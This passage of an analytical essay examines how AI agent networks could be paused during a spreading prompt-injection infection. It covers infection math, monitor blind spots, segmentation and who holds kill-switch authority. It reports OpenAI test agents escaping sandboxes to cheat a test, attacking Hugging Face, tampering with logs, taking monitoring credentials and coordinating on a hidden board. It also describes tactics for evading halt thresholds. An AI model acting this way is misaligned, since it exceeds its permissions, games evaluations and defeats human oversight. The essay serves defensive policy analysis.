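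The infection reaches 1 percent of agents after about 66 minutes. Suppose defenders notice it at that point and need ten minutes to start a halt. In those ten minutes, the ratio of compromised to uncompromised agents doubles twice, so 3.9 percent of agents, or about 39,000, are compromised when the halt begins. Without a halt, half of all agents would be compromised 23 minutes later, and 99 percent within the hour.

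A four-hour halt that stops all interactions between agents keeps the share of compromised agents at 3.9 percent. If the halt stops only 90 percent of interactions, the infection spreads as far in four hours as it normally would in 24 minutes.

| Coverage | Normal spread that fits into the four hours | Share compromised at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 3.9% |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 5.3% |
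| 95% | 12 minutes | 18% |
| 90% | 24 minutes | 53% |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 97% |

A pause that stops 90 percent of interactions leaves ten times as many open as one that stops 99 percent. The table assumes that the remaining interactions are spread evenly among the agents. If those interactions only connect a few thousand agents inside one company, the infection will soon run out of new agents to reach, but it could spread much faster than the table suggests if they include a channel that every agent reads.

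Late detection is just as damaging. If the halt begins 20 minutes, rather than ten, after the infection reaches 1 percent, 14 percent of agents are compromised. The share rises to 39 percent after 30 minutes and 98 percent after an hour. Detecting the infection at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would raise the alarm only 17 minutes earlier, but if defenders then took ten minutes to start the halt, they would have about 4,000 agents to clean instead of 39,000.

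The time a pause would buy depends on how quickly the compromise spreads. If the number of compromised agents initially doubled every minute, a ten-minute delay would let the infection grow from 1 percent of agents to 91 percent. Wang and Saxena note that Slammer, an Internet worm, infected most of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, so a halt that took people that long to approve would have been no use against it.

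### What has to change before agents restart

Suppose defenders clean 99 percent of the 39,000 compromised agents during the halt and miss about 390. If nothing else has changed, 3.9 percent of agents will be compromised again about 34 minutes after the restart. Cleaning 99.9 percent would only extend that to 50 minutes. Even this much cleaning would be hard, because defenders don't know in advance which agents are compromised. To inspect all one million agents in four hours, they would have to check more than 4,000 a minute.

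Cleaning also leaves an agent as gullible as it was before, so the same prompt can compromise it again. To stop the infection from regrowing, defenders have to protect agents, including ones that were never compromised. If a share v of all agents, chosen at random, can no longer be compromised, the reproduction number drops from R to R × (1 − v). This is below 1 only if:

v > 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to protect more than 53 percent of agents at an R of 2.14, and more than 66 percent at 2.96. If they fall short, one missed agent can restart the outbreak. The logistic example has no such threshold, because its compromised agents go on infecting others forever. Protecting some agents there would only slow the spread.

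Defenders can also reopen with lower values of k or p for everyone. With a success rate of 10.7 percent, cutting the number of readers per message from 20 to nine lowers R to 0.96. The infection would then die out, but slowly. Each missed agent would lead to R further compromises on average, then R², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) including itself. At an R of 0.96 that is about 27 agents, so the 390 missed agents would turn into more than 10,000. With five readers per message, the total would be about two for each missed agent. It would be safer to restart with far fewer readers than the threshold allows and raise the number later.

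Lowering p is hard because, as with Morris II, there is no bug to patch. Wang and Saxena cite research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defenses against prompt injection, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. But during a pause, defenders only need to block one prompt they have already seen, at least until the attacker rewrites it.

A filter developed for Morris II caught every prompt that copies itself in its own evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless messages. At a million harmless messages an hour, it would raise 15,000 false alarms an hour, which might be acceptable for a few hours after a restart. *Prompt Infection* reports that labeling messages from other agents, combined with other defenses, made its attack significantly less successful.

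The 53 and 66 percent thresholds are based on the assumption that all agents have about the same number of readers. In real networks, that number often varies much more. Wang and Saxena point to research on networks in which a few members have an enormous number of connections, where the threshold for an infection to persist falls toward zero. Protecting a random half of the agents in such a network would achieve little, so defenders should start with the agents that have the most readers.

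Replacing compromised agents with agents built on a different model might also lower p. Twelve of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed use the same model family, so a prompt tuned to that family would work at almost every step. But a different model might be fooled just as easily, since a believable request doesn't depend on the details of one model's software.

### Recovery and memory

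Gu and colleagues derived a threshold for an infection to persist among agents that can recover without help. In their model, a compromised agent asks the questions in half of its chats and infects its partner in those chats with probability β. It recovers with probability γ in each round. It therefore infects about β/2 others per round and stays compromised for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R, the number of agents it infects before recovering, is about β/(2γ). The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, for example, R is 4, and the infection settles at 75 percent of the agents.

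A pause would not help these agents recover, because they recover only when images from new chats push the doctored one out of their albums, and a pause stops new chats too. A partial pause would slow infection and recovery equally, leaving R unchanged.

Watching how agents behave won't find every compromised one either. In the same model, an agent that carries the image can do nothing harmful in a given round and still pass it on.

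Many text-based agents keep memories for much longer than a few chats. Wang and Saxena audited the code of seven trading designs and found that four store memories without checking them. In TradingAgents, the model can forge entries in its own decision log by writing text that looks like the separator between entries. Restarting such an agent does not clean it, since it reads the same memories again. Wang and Saxena also cite research on crypto agents, which found that planted memories worked more often than injected prompts and that defenses against prompt injection did little once the memory was corrupted.

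They recommend memory that records who wrote each entry and reveals any tampering. Defenders could then remove every entry from a compromised agent and look for decisions those entries influenced. Without such a record, defenders could restore every agent from a backup. In the worked example, the first agent was compromised 76 minutes before the halt, so a two-hour-old backup would be clean, but restoring it would lose two hours of legitimate work.

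Defenders might not know when the infection began, because a planted note could sit unread in an agent's memory for weeks before the agent retrieves it for a task. The email that started the outbreak could also still be in someone's inbox and compromise the agent again after defenders restore it.

### What monitors can miss

Defenders have to notice an outbreak before they can halt it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes mathematically how well automated monitors can detect an agent that has gone wrong. The work is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

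Their monitors check an agent at fixed intervals. If Δ is the interval, α the tolerated false-alarm level, and D a measure of how much each check reveals, the average delay before detection is:

Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α)/D)

In their example, monitors check a trading agent every tenth of a second, with α at 0.001 and D at 0.2. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds. The agent's position is drifting toward a risk limit it will reach in 20 seconds, so there is time to intervene. If the monitors checked every 30 seconds instead, detection would take more than 17 minutes by the same formula, and the agent would pass the limit long before then.

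Some faults go undetected no matter how often the monitors check. Suppose the monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what each one affects. A compromised agent could switch from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting them in the main version of the code without changing the count. Detecting this would require a monitor that records the targets, since adding more monitors that count deletions wouldn't help.

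Monitors that rely on the same source share its errors. If half of the variance in each monitor's error comes from a shared source, averaging five monitors reduces the variance by 40 percent, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 50 percent. An attacker who forges an audit log can fool every monitor that reads it.

The monitors may be compromised as well, particularly if they are AI agents. A single dishonest monitor can shift the average of their reports by any amount. The median resists this as long as fewer than half of the monitors are dishonest, but Nagaraj and Lee calculate that using it makes detection about 57 percent slower.

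They also recommend monitoring what agents try to do as well as what happens, because a control that keeps results normal hides evidence of a fault. If defenders switch every agent off during a pause, they learn nothing more about which ones are compromised. If they let the agents keep working but hold back every message and order, they may see a compromised agent try to send the attacker's prompt. They would still miss agents with dormant instructions.

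### Splitting agents into segments

Defenders can also limit an infection before anyone notices it by dividing the agents into groups that can't reach each other. Nagaraj and Lee study this with a large random network. Their version of R is the average number of connections per agent times the chance that an infection crosses a connection. If R is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the agents, where:

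S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

At an R of 2, an outbreak reaches about 80 percent of the agents. If the operator has split them into 16 isolated segments of equal size, an outbreak that starts in one segment can reach only about 80 percent of that segment, or 5 percent of all agents. Segments would also make a halt less disruptive, since defenders could stop one and leave the other 15 running.

This limit holds only for an infection that starts in one place. An attacker who plants a prompt in all 16 segments can still reach 80 percent of the agents.

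The segments also have to block ordinary messages. Suppose a company gives each department's agents separate passwords and tools but lets all agents email each other. Nagaraj and Lee treat access and messaging as two layers of connections. In one of their examples, stolen access and shared tools alone give an R of 0.8, so an infection dies out. Persuasive messages between agents add 0.4, raising R to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31 percent of the agents. If messages alone have an R above 1, splitting up the passwords and tools no longer limits the outbreak, however many segments there are.

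Adding the two layers' reproduction numbers assumes that an agent compromised through either layer can infect others through both. If an agent that was only persuaded can spread the compromise only by persuading others, then an outbreak requires one layer's reproduction number to exceed 1 by itself.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A pause can't bring back money that has left the bank or data that has reached an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no control applied while agents are running can lower the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. If such events happen at random at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a time T is:

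1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of one in a thousand per day, the probability over 100 days is about 9.5 percent. They conclude that adding monitors or giving them more authority to intervene does not change this probability. Only removing the agent's ability to take the action lowers it, for example by withdrawing its access to a production database or setting a hard limit on orders before they reach an exchange.

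Nagaraj and Lee's argument assumes that the irreversible act takes no time and that its rate depends only on what the agent is able to do, not on any intervention while it runs. They call this assumption commit exogeneity. The conclusion follows almost immediately, since the assumption already rules out an effect of runtime controls on the rate. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption. They defend it by pointing out that a halt helps only if it begins before the act, but the controller learns of the act only when it happens.

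This argument is convincing for a single agent that deletes a database without warning. But in an outbreak, the spreading messages can serve as a warning, and most of the harm is still to come when the first agents misbehave. Suppose each compromised agent in the worked example makes one fraudulent payment an hour. By the time the halt begins, they will have made about 4,800 payments, which the halt can't recover. Without a halt, they would make another 3.6 million over the next four hours.

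The halt prevents more than 99 percent of the losses, but it doesn't lower the probability of at least one irreversible loss, which was already close to 1. Nagaraj and Lee are right that a halt may well come too late if a single act would be catastrophic, but it can prevent most of the damage when that damage adds up from many smaller acts.

A pause could work better if it stopped actions before they took effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their assumption fails when there is a gap between starting an action and making it final, such as a settlement delay or a confirmation step. The risk then becomes partly controllable, and more so once the gap is longer than the time needed to detect the problem and react. They classify this delay as prevention because the operator has to build it in beforehand.

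Suppose the bank in the worked example holds every payment by an agent for 30 minutes and cancels the pending ones when the halt begins. Only payments from the first 46 minutes of the outbreak are then final, which reduces the number of completed fraudulent payments from 4,800 to about 76. A fairly short hold is so effective because most of the fraudulent payments come in the last few minutes before the halt, when the most agents are compromised. The hold would have to last at least 76 minutes to stop all of them.

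The hold can't replace the halt, because without a halt the bank would still release the fraudulent payments half an hour later. The hold also delays every honest payment, and it works only for actions that can wait. A bank could reasonably hold large transfers for half an hour, as could a software company with requests to delete data. But an agent that trades shares or answers customers would be of little use if every order and message took 30 minutes to go out. An attacker needs only a message to leak data or pass a malicious prompt to another agent.

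## Who could pause AI agents, on what signal, and would the pause hold?

In the last section's example, one order stopped all interactions among a million agents. Real agents belong to many companies and run on many platforms, so no single operator can stop them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator from claims over the interruption if it started such a halt.

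### Three proposals

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a halt for a market built for AI agents. The market would be separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and every agent in it would have an identity tied to its legal owner. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents, and respond in steps. The mildest step would make transactions more expensive or limit how many requests the fastest agents can send. The strongest would pause all "non-essential" activity across the system. Full activity would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

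Suppose a group of agents that normally makes 100 purchases a minute suddenly makes 2,000. The market might first limit that group to 200 a minute, and pause all agents only if similar bursts appeared elsewhere. But today's agents mostly work on the open internet, where nobody controls all the channels they use. Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network and acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

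Reid and colleagues look at marketplaces where agents from different companies meet under shared rules. In one of their examples, a seller of insurance or energy cuts its price slightly, and many shopping agents switch their customers to it at once. The seller responds to the rush by raising its price, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, which does the same. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. If agents and sellers each react within a second, this cycle can repeat 1,800 times an hour, but with a ten-minute delay on each switch, it can repeat at most six times. The marketplace would also measure how closely agents' actions match, and slow or pause trading if they matched too closely.

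The Bank of England is at an earlier stage. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, asked in a June 30 speech, *Agents of change*, whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets are resilient enough without new guardrails, and whether agents' goals could take public policy into account.

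The halt is still a research question, and the Bank has not announced a plan to build one. But Seers (2026) reports the speech as a change, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. In April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so the Bank may have some time. Its idea would be the easiest of the three to enforce, because exchanges can already stop trading.

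### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

None of these halts has been tested in a real emergency, but OpenAI had to stop its own agents several times in 2026. In July, agents the company was testing broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to cheat on a difficult cybersecurity test.

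OpenAI let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and found that 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

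OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
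| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family. |
| July 29 | Staff shut down one more version that they had missed. |

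The interruption from July 5 to 7 did not hold. OpenAI staff closed the known route onto the internet, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But they restarted the tests without changing the models, which had learned during training to get around such limits. By the end of July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board. Cleaning an infected agent has a similar weakness if it leaves the agent just as easy to fool.

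In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

The two companies also spent days investigating the same attack separately. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI finally learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

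By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI needed nine more days to find the last running version of the model family, although it owned every copy and had full authority to stop them. An order to many companies would depend on each one having a better list of what it is running than OpenAI had.

On July 25 OpenAI extended the pause well beyond the test, stopping all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models in response to the incident. It decides case by case which work with the affected models may restart, with monitoring, review and limits on network access. In early July, by contrast, it had restarted the cybersecurity tests two days after staff found the takeover.

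OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The process could still be too slow to contain an infection, since the two steps can take an hour. If the number of compromised agents doubles every five minutes, one agent can turn into about 4,000 in that time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when alerted staff don't respond.

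The company believes its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a different kind of failure.

Most of what we know about the response comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, a period that excludes both the decision in June to let the test continue and the shutdown after July 19. A reader commenting on the investigators' forum post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, suggested that the law should require AI companies to accept outside investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity. Such a law would work like a circuit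 breaker, triggering an investigation at a threshold the company doesn't control.

### What could replace the price

A fall in a share's price is much of the harm that a market halt is meant to limit, so the exchange can measure the harm directly. For agents, a halt would usually have to rely on signs that harm may be on its way. Here are four candidates:

| Signal | What it could detect | What else could cause it |
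|---|---|---|
| Message volume | A prompt that copies itself, or agents coordinating | A busy shopping day |
| Correlated actions | Many sound agents making a problem worse together | A sensible response to true news |
| Resource use | Agents taking over computers or flooding a service | A large legitimate job |
| Confirmed compromises | An infection | Very little, but confirmation takes time |

OpenAI had meant to keep the 1,200 agents apart in July, so an alarm that responded to any message between them could have gone off at the first one. Unusually heavy traffic would have been a poor signal, because 70,000 messages over seven days average about seven a minute, which is not unusual for that many agents. Message volume is therefore a more useful signal on channels where agents should send each other few or no messages than on channels where they talk all day.

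Heavy resource use exposed the problem. By July 4 the agents were using the internal software service so much that it stopped working. Staff investigated and confirmed that agents had gained administrator access, which they had first done on June 26. Waiting for a confirmed compromise avoids most false alarms but causes a delay, which was nine days in this case.

Neither signal helps much when no agent is compromised. The shopping agents that all switch to the same insurer may send a normal number of messages and use few resources. A marketplace could detect them by measuring what share of agents take the same action within a minute. It would then have to distinguish a harmful rush from, for example, thousands of agents returning a newly recalled product.

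### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a serious failure begins to spread in one hour out of every 10,000, or about once every 14 months. Software checks the agents every hour. It detects 99 percent of real failures and raises a false alarm in only 1 percent of normal hours, which sounds very accurate. The probability that an alarm is real is:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

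Over 10,000 hours, the software raises about 100 false alarms and one real one. If every alarm led to a four-hour pause, agents would be idle for about 400 hours. The pauses would be worth it only if stopping the one real failure prevented more than about 100 times the harm that a single pause causes. That may be true of a failure that could spread to a million agents, but it is less likely if each pause also stops payments and deliveries.

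Requiring two signals would reduce false alarms. If the second signal also gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal hours, and the two are independent, both would give false alarms in the same hour only once in 10,000 normal hours. About half of the remaining alarms would be real, and the software would still detect 98 percent of failures. But the signals probably wouldn't be independent. Many false alarms would pass both checks because a busy shopping day, for example, raises both message volume and resource use.

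The steps that Tomašev and colleagues propose are a better answer. A weak signal could slow a few agents for five minutes, which would disrupt little even if it happened 100 times. A wider pause would require stronger evidence. American stock markets already work this way. They routinely pause trading in single stocks but very rarely halt the whole market.

OpenAI can accept a rule to pause whenever staff are still unsure after 30 minutes because the rule covers its own research and tests, where a false alarm mostly delays the company's work. A bank that applied the same rule to the agents that process its customers' payments would stop those payments many times when nothing was wrong.

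### Attackers who plan for the halt

An attacker who knows the threshold for a pause can stay below it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this on their own, for instance by spacing out their transactions. They recommend hidden triggers that change over time, as in a financial audit, where a company doesn't know which records the auditor will check. Reid and colleagues also want to keep trigger conditions secret.

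A secret limit on how many messages an agent can send may not stay secret. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000 messages a minute, an attacker can send 500, see whether the system slows the agent down, and then try 250 or 750 depending on the result. Halving the range this way finds the limit in about ten tries. Changing the limit at random would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for the owners of honest agents to know what they are allowed to do.

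An attacker can also spread the activity over many identities. If each agent is limited to 100 messages a minute, someone with 50 agents can still send 5,000. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents per person. Limits would have to apply to owners as well as agents, which would require reliable records of who owns each agent.

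The opposite tactic is to trigger the halt on purpose. If a surge of messages pauses every agent in a hospital network, an attacker can cause the pause by sending the surge, without breaking into the hospital. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on high-risk tasks, and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. A deposit could make such an attack expensive, but if the attacker has compromised someone else's agent, the agent's owner would lose the money. A more useful defense is to stop the agents that cause the surge before stopping those that receive it.

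Someone who gained control of the halt itself could do more damage. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or agents might disable a central halting system, bypass it or use it as a weapon. OpenAI's agents came close to the first of these on July 19, when they obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. METR and Redwood also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate. Similar tampering could defeat a halt that relies on logs for its signals.

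A forged order to restart agents is as dangerous as a forged order to stop them. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because it recognized it had no authority to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A system for pausing agents should therefore accept only orders with a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The software around the agent should check the signature, because the agent may believe whatever it reads.

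### Who can stop what

Several kinds of organization can stop some agents already:

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Its own agents | Other owners' agents, including those its agents have hired |
| Model provider | Agents that use models on its servers | Agents that use other models or downloaded copies |
| Cloud host | Programs on its machines | Agents on other machines |
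| Platform or payment network | Messages, transactions or payments that pass through it | Activity elsewhere |
| Government | Companies that must obey its laws | Operators abroad, or ones that ignore the order |

Model providers probably have the greatest reach. If many companies build their agents on the same hosted model, its provider can stop all of those agents by refusing their requests, without knowing what each one does. But the provider often can't tell a hospital's agent from one that plans holidays, so it might have to stop both.

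Payment networks can be more selective. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and banks involved recognize when an agent made a purchase. In principle, they could refuse agents' purchases for an hour while people kept using their cards. This would resemble South Korea's sidecar, which suspends computer-driven orders while ordinary share trading continues.

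A government could order several of these companies to act at the same time, which no company can do. But agents work across borders, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that international agreements may be necessary to avoid safe havens for harmful agents. Agreeing on such an order during an attack would take far too long, so governments would have to settle beforehand who may give it, how long it may last, and who pays for the damage if the order turns out to be a mistake.

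Even an owner can fail to stop its own agents. One agent may have passed part of its job to another, which carries on after the first one stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that an effective stop requires a record of every task that agents have delegated. An agent that checks only once whether it may act would also miss a later pause. In a similar example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation, but the agent agrees to a price above the new limit because it checked the limit only at the start.

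Credentials that expire quickly could solve this problem. If an agent needed a new one every ten minutes to use a platform, the issuer could stop it within ten minutes by refusing to renew. Platforms would only have to reject expired credentials, and the agent wouldn't have to cooperate. But Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal works badly for long-running agents. An attack that disabled the issuer would also stop every honest agent.

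Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but no one does this for agents that people run themselves. Anyone can run an open model with an open-source agent framework such as OpenClaw on a private computer, and no model provider can switch the resulting agent off. These agents may not be much weaker than commercial ones. Breeden said that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months.

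A pause could slow an infection even among the agents it can't stop, because they would have fewer agents to infect. Suppose each compromised agent has 20 randomly chosen readers, and 10.7 percent of them fall for the attacker's prompt, as in the last section. The reproduction number is then 2.14. If a pause stops nine out of ten agents, a compromised agent that keeps running has on average only two active readers, and its reproduction number falls to about 0.21, so the infection would die out among the active agents too.

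This depends on the agents' contacts being random. If people who run their own agents mostly connect them to one another, most of the agents that read an escaped agent's messages will also have escaped the pause, and the infection will continue among them. The attacker's messages would also still be waiting for the stopped agents, so defenders would have to screen the backlog before restarting them.

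Asking agents to stop does not ensure that they will. When one of OpenAI's agents asked the others to wait during the attack, some did. Another agent complained that a group whose activity was blocking its work had "ignored our pause requests." The agents had no authority over one another, so their responses don't show how they would have treated an order from OpenAI. But they had already ignored the limits that OpenAI set for them. Reid and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which agents copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and evade shutdown. The researchers place this at the edge of what companies that use agents can prevent.

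### What else would stop

Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity, but they don't define "non-essential". An agent that schedules a hospital's operating rooms is presumably essential. But if it also reads messages from suppliers' agents, the infection could still spread through it if it were exempt. Exempting particular actions would be safer than exempting whole agents. The agent could keep reading the hospital's own records and updating the schedule, while the hospital blocked its messages to and from the outside. Every business would want its agents exempted, so someone would have to draw up the list of exemptions before an emergency.

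The delays from a pause can last much longer than the pause itself. Suppose a bank's agents process 20,000 payments an hour, and its staff can handle 500 an hour by hand. After a four-hour pause, 78,000 payments are waiting. When the agents restart, 20,000 new payments still arrive every hour. If the agents can process 25,000 an hour, they need almost 16 hours to clear the backlog.

Stopping agents halfway through a task also causes damage. An agent booking a trip may have paid for the flight but not booked the hotel, or a supplier may have shipped goods that the buyer's agent has not yet paid for. Tomašev and colleagues call for procedures that let agents resume safely, and Reid and colleagues call for periods in which people can cancel important transactions. Both would reduce the damage from a pause, but the businesses involved have to arrange them in advance.

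Defenders are the hardest case for a pause. After the July attack, OpenAI used its own models to search for weaknesses in its research systems. Pausing all hosted models would stop defenders from doing this, while an attacker with a downloaded model could carry on. Exempting defenders' agents seems sensible, though an attacker who compromised one would gain its often broad access to the systems it protects.

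Some services could prepare to run without their agents. Breeden asked whether banks need stronger backup arrangements for cyberattacks, such as a separate system or a way for one bank to take over another's basic functions. She gave the example of Ukraine's "Power Banking" program, which began in 2022. A hospital or bank with such a backup could accept a pause of several hours. One that had replaced its staff with agents and kept no alternative would have good reason to ask for an exemption or ignore the order.
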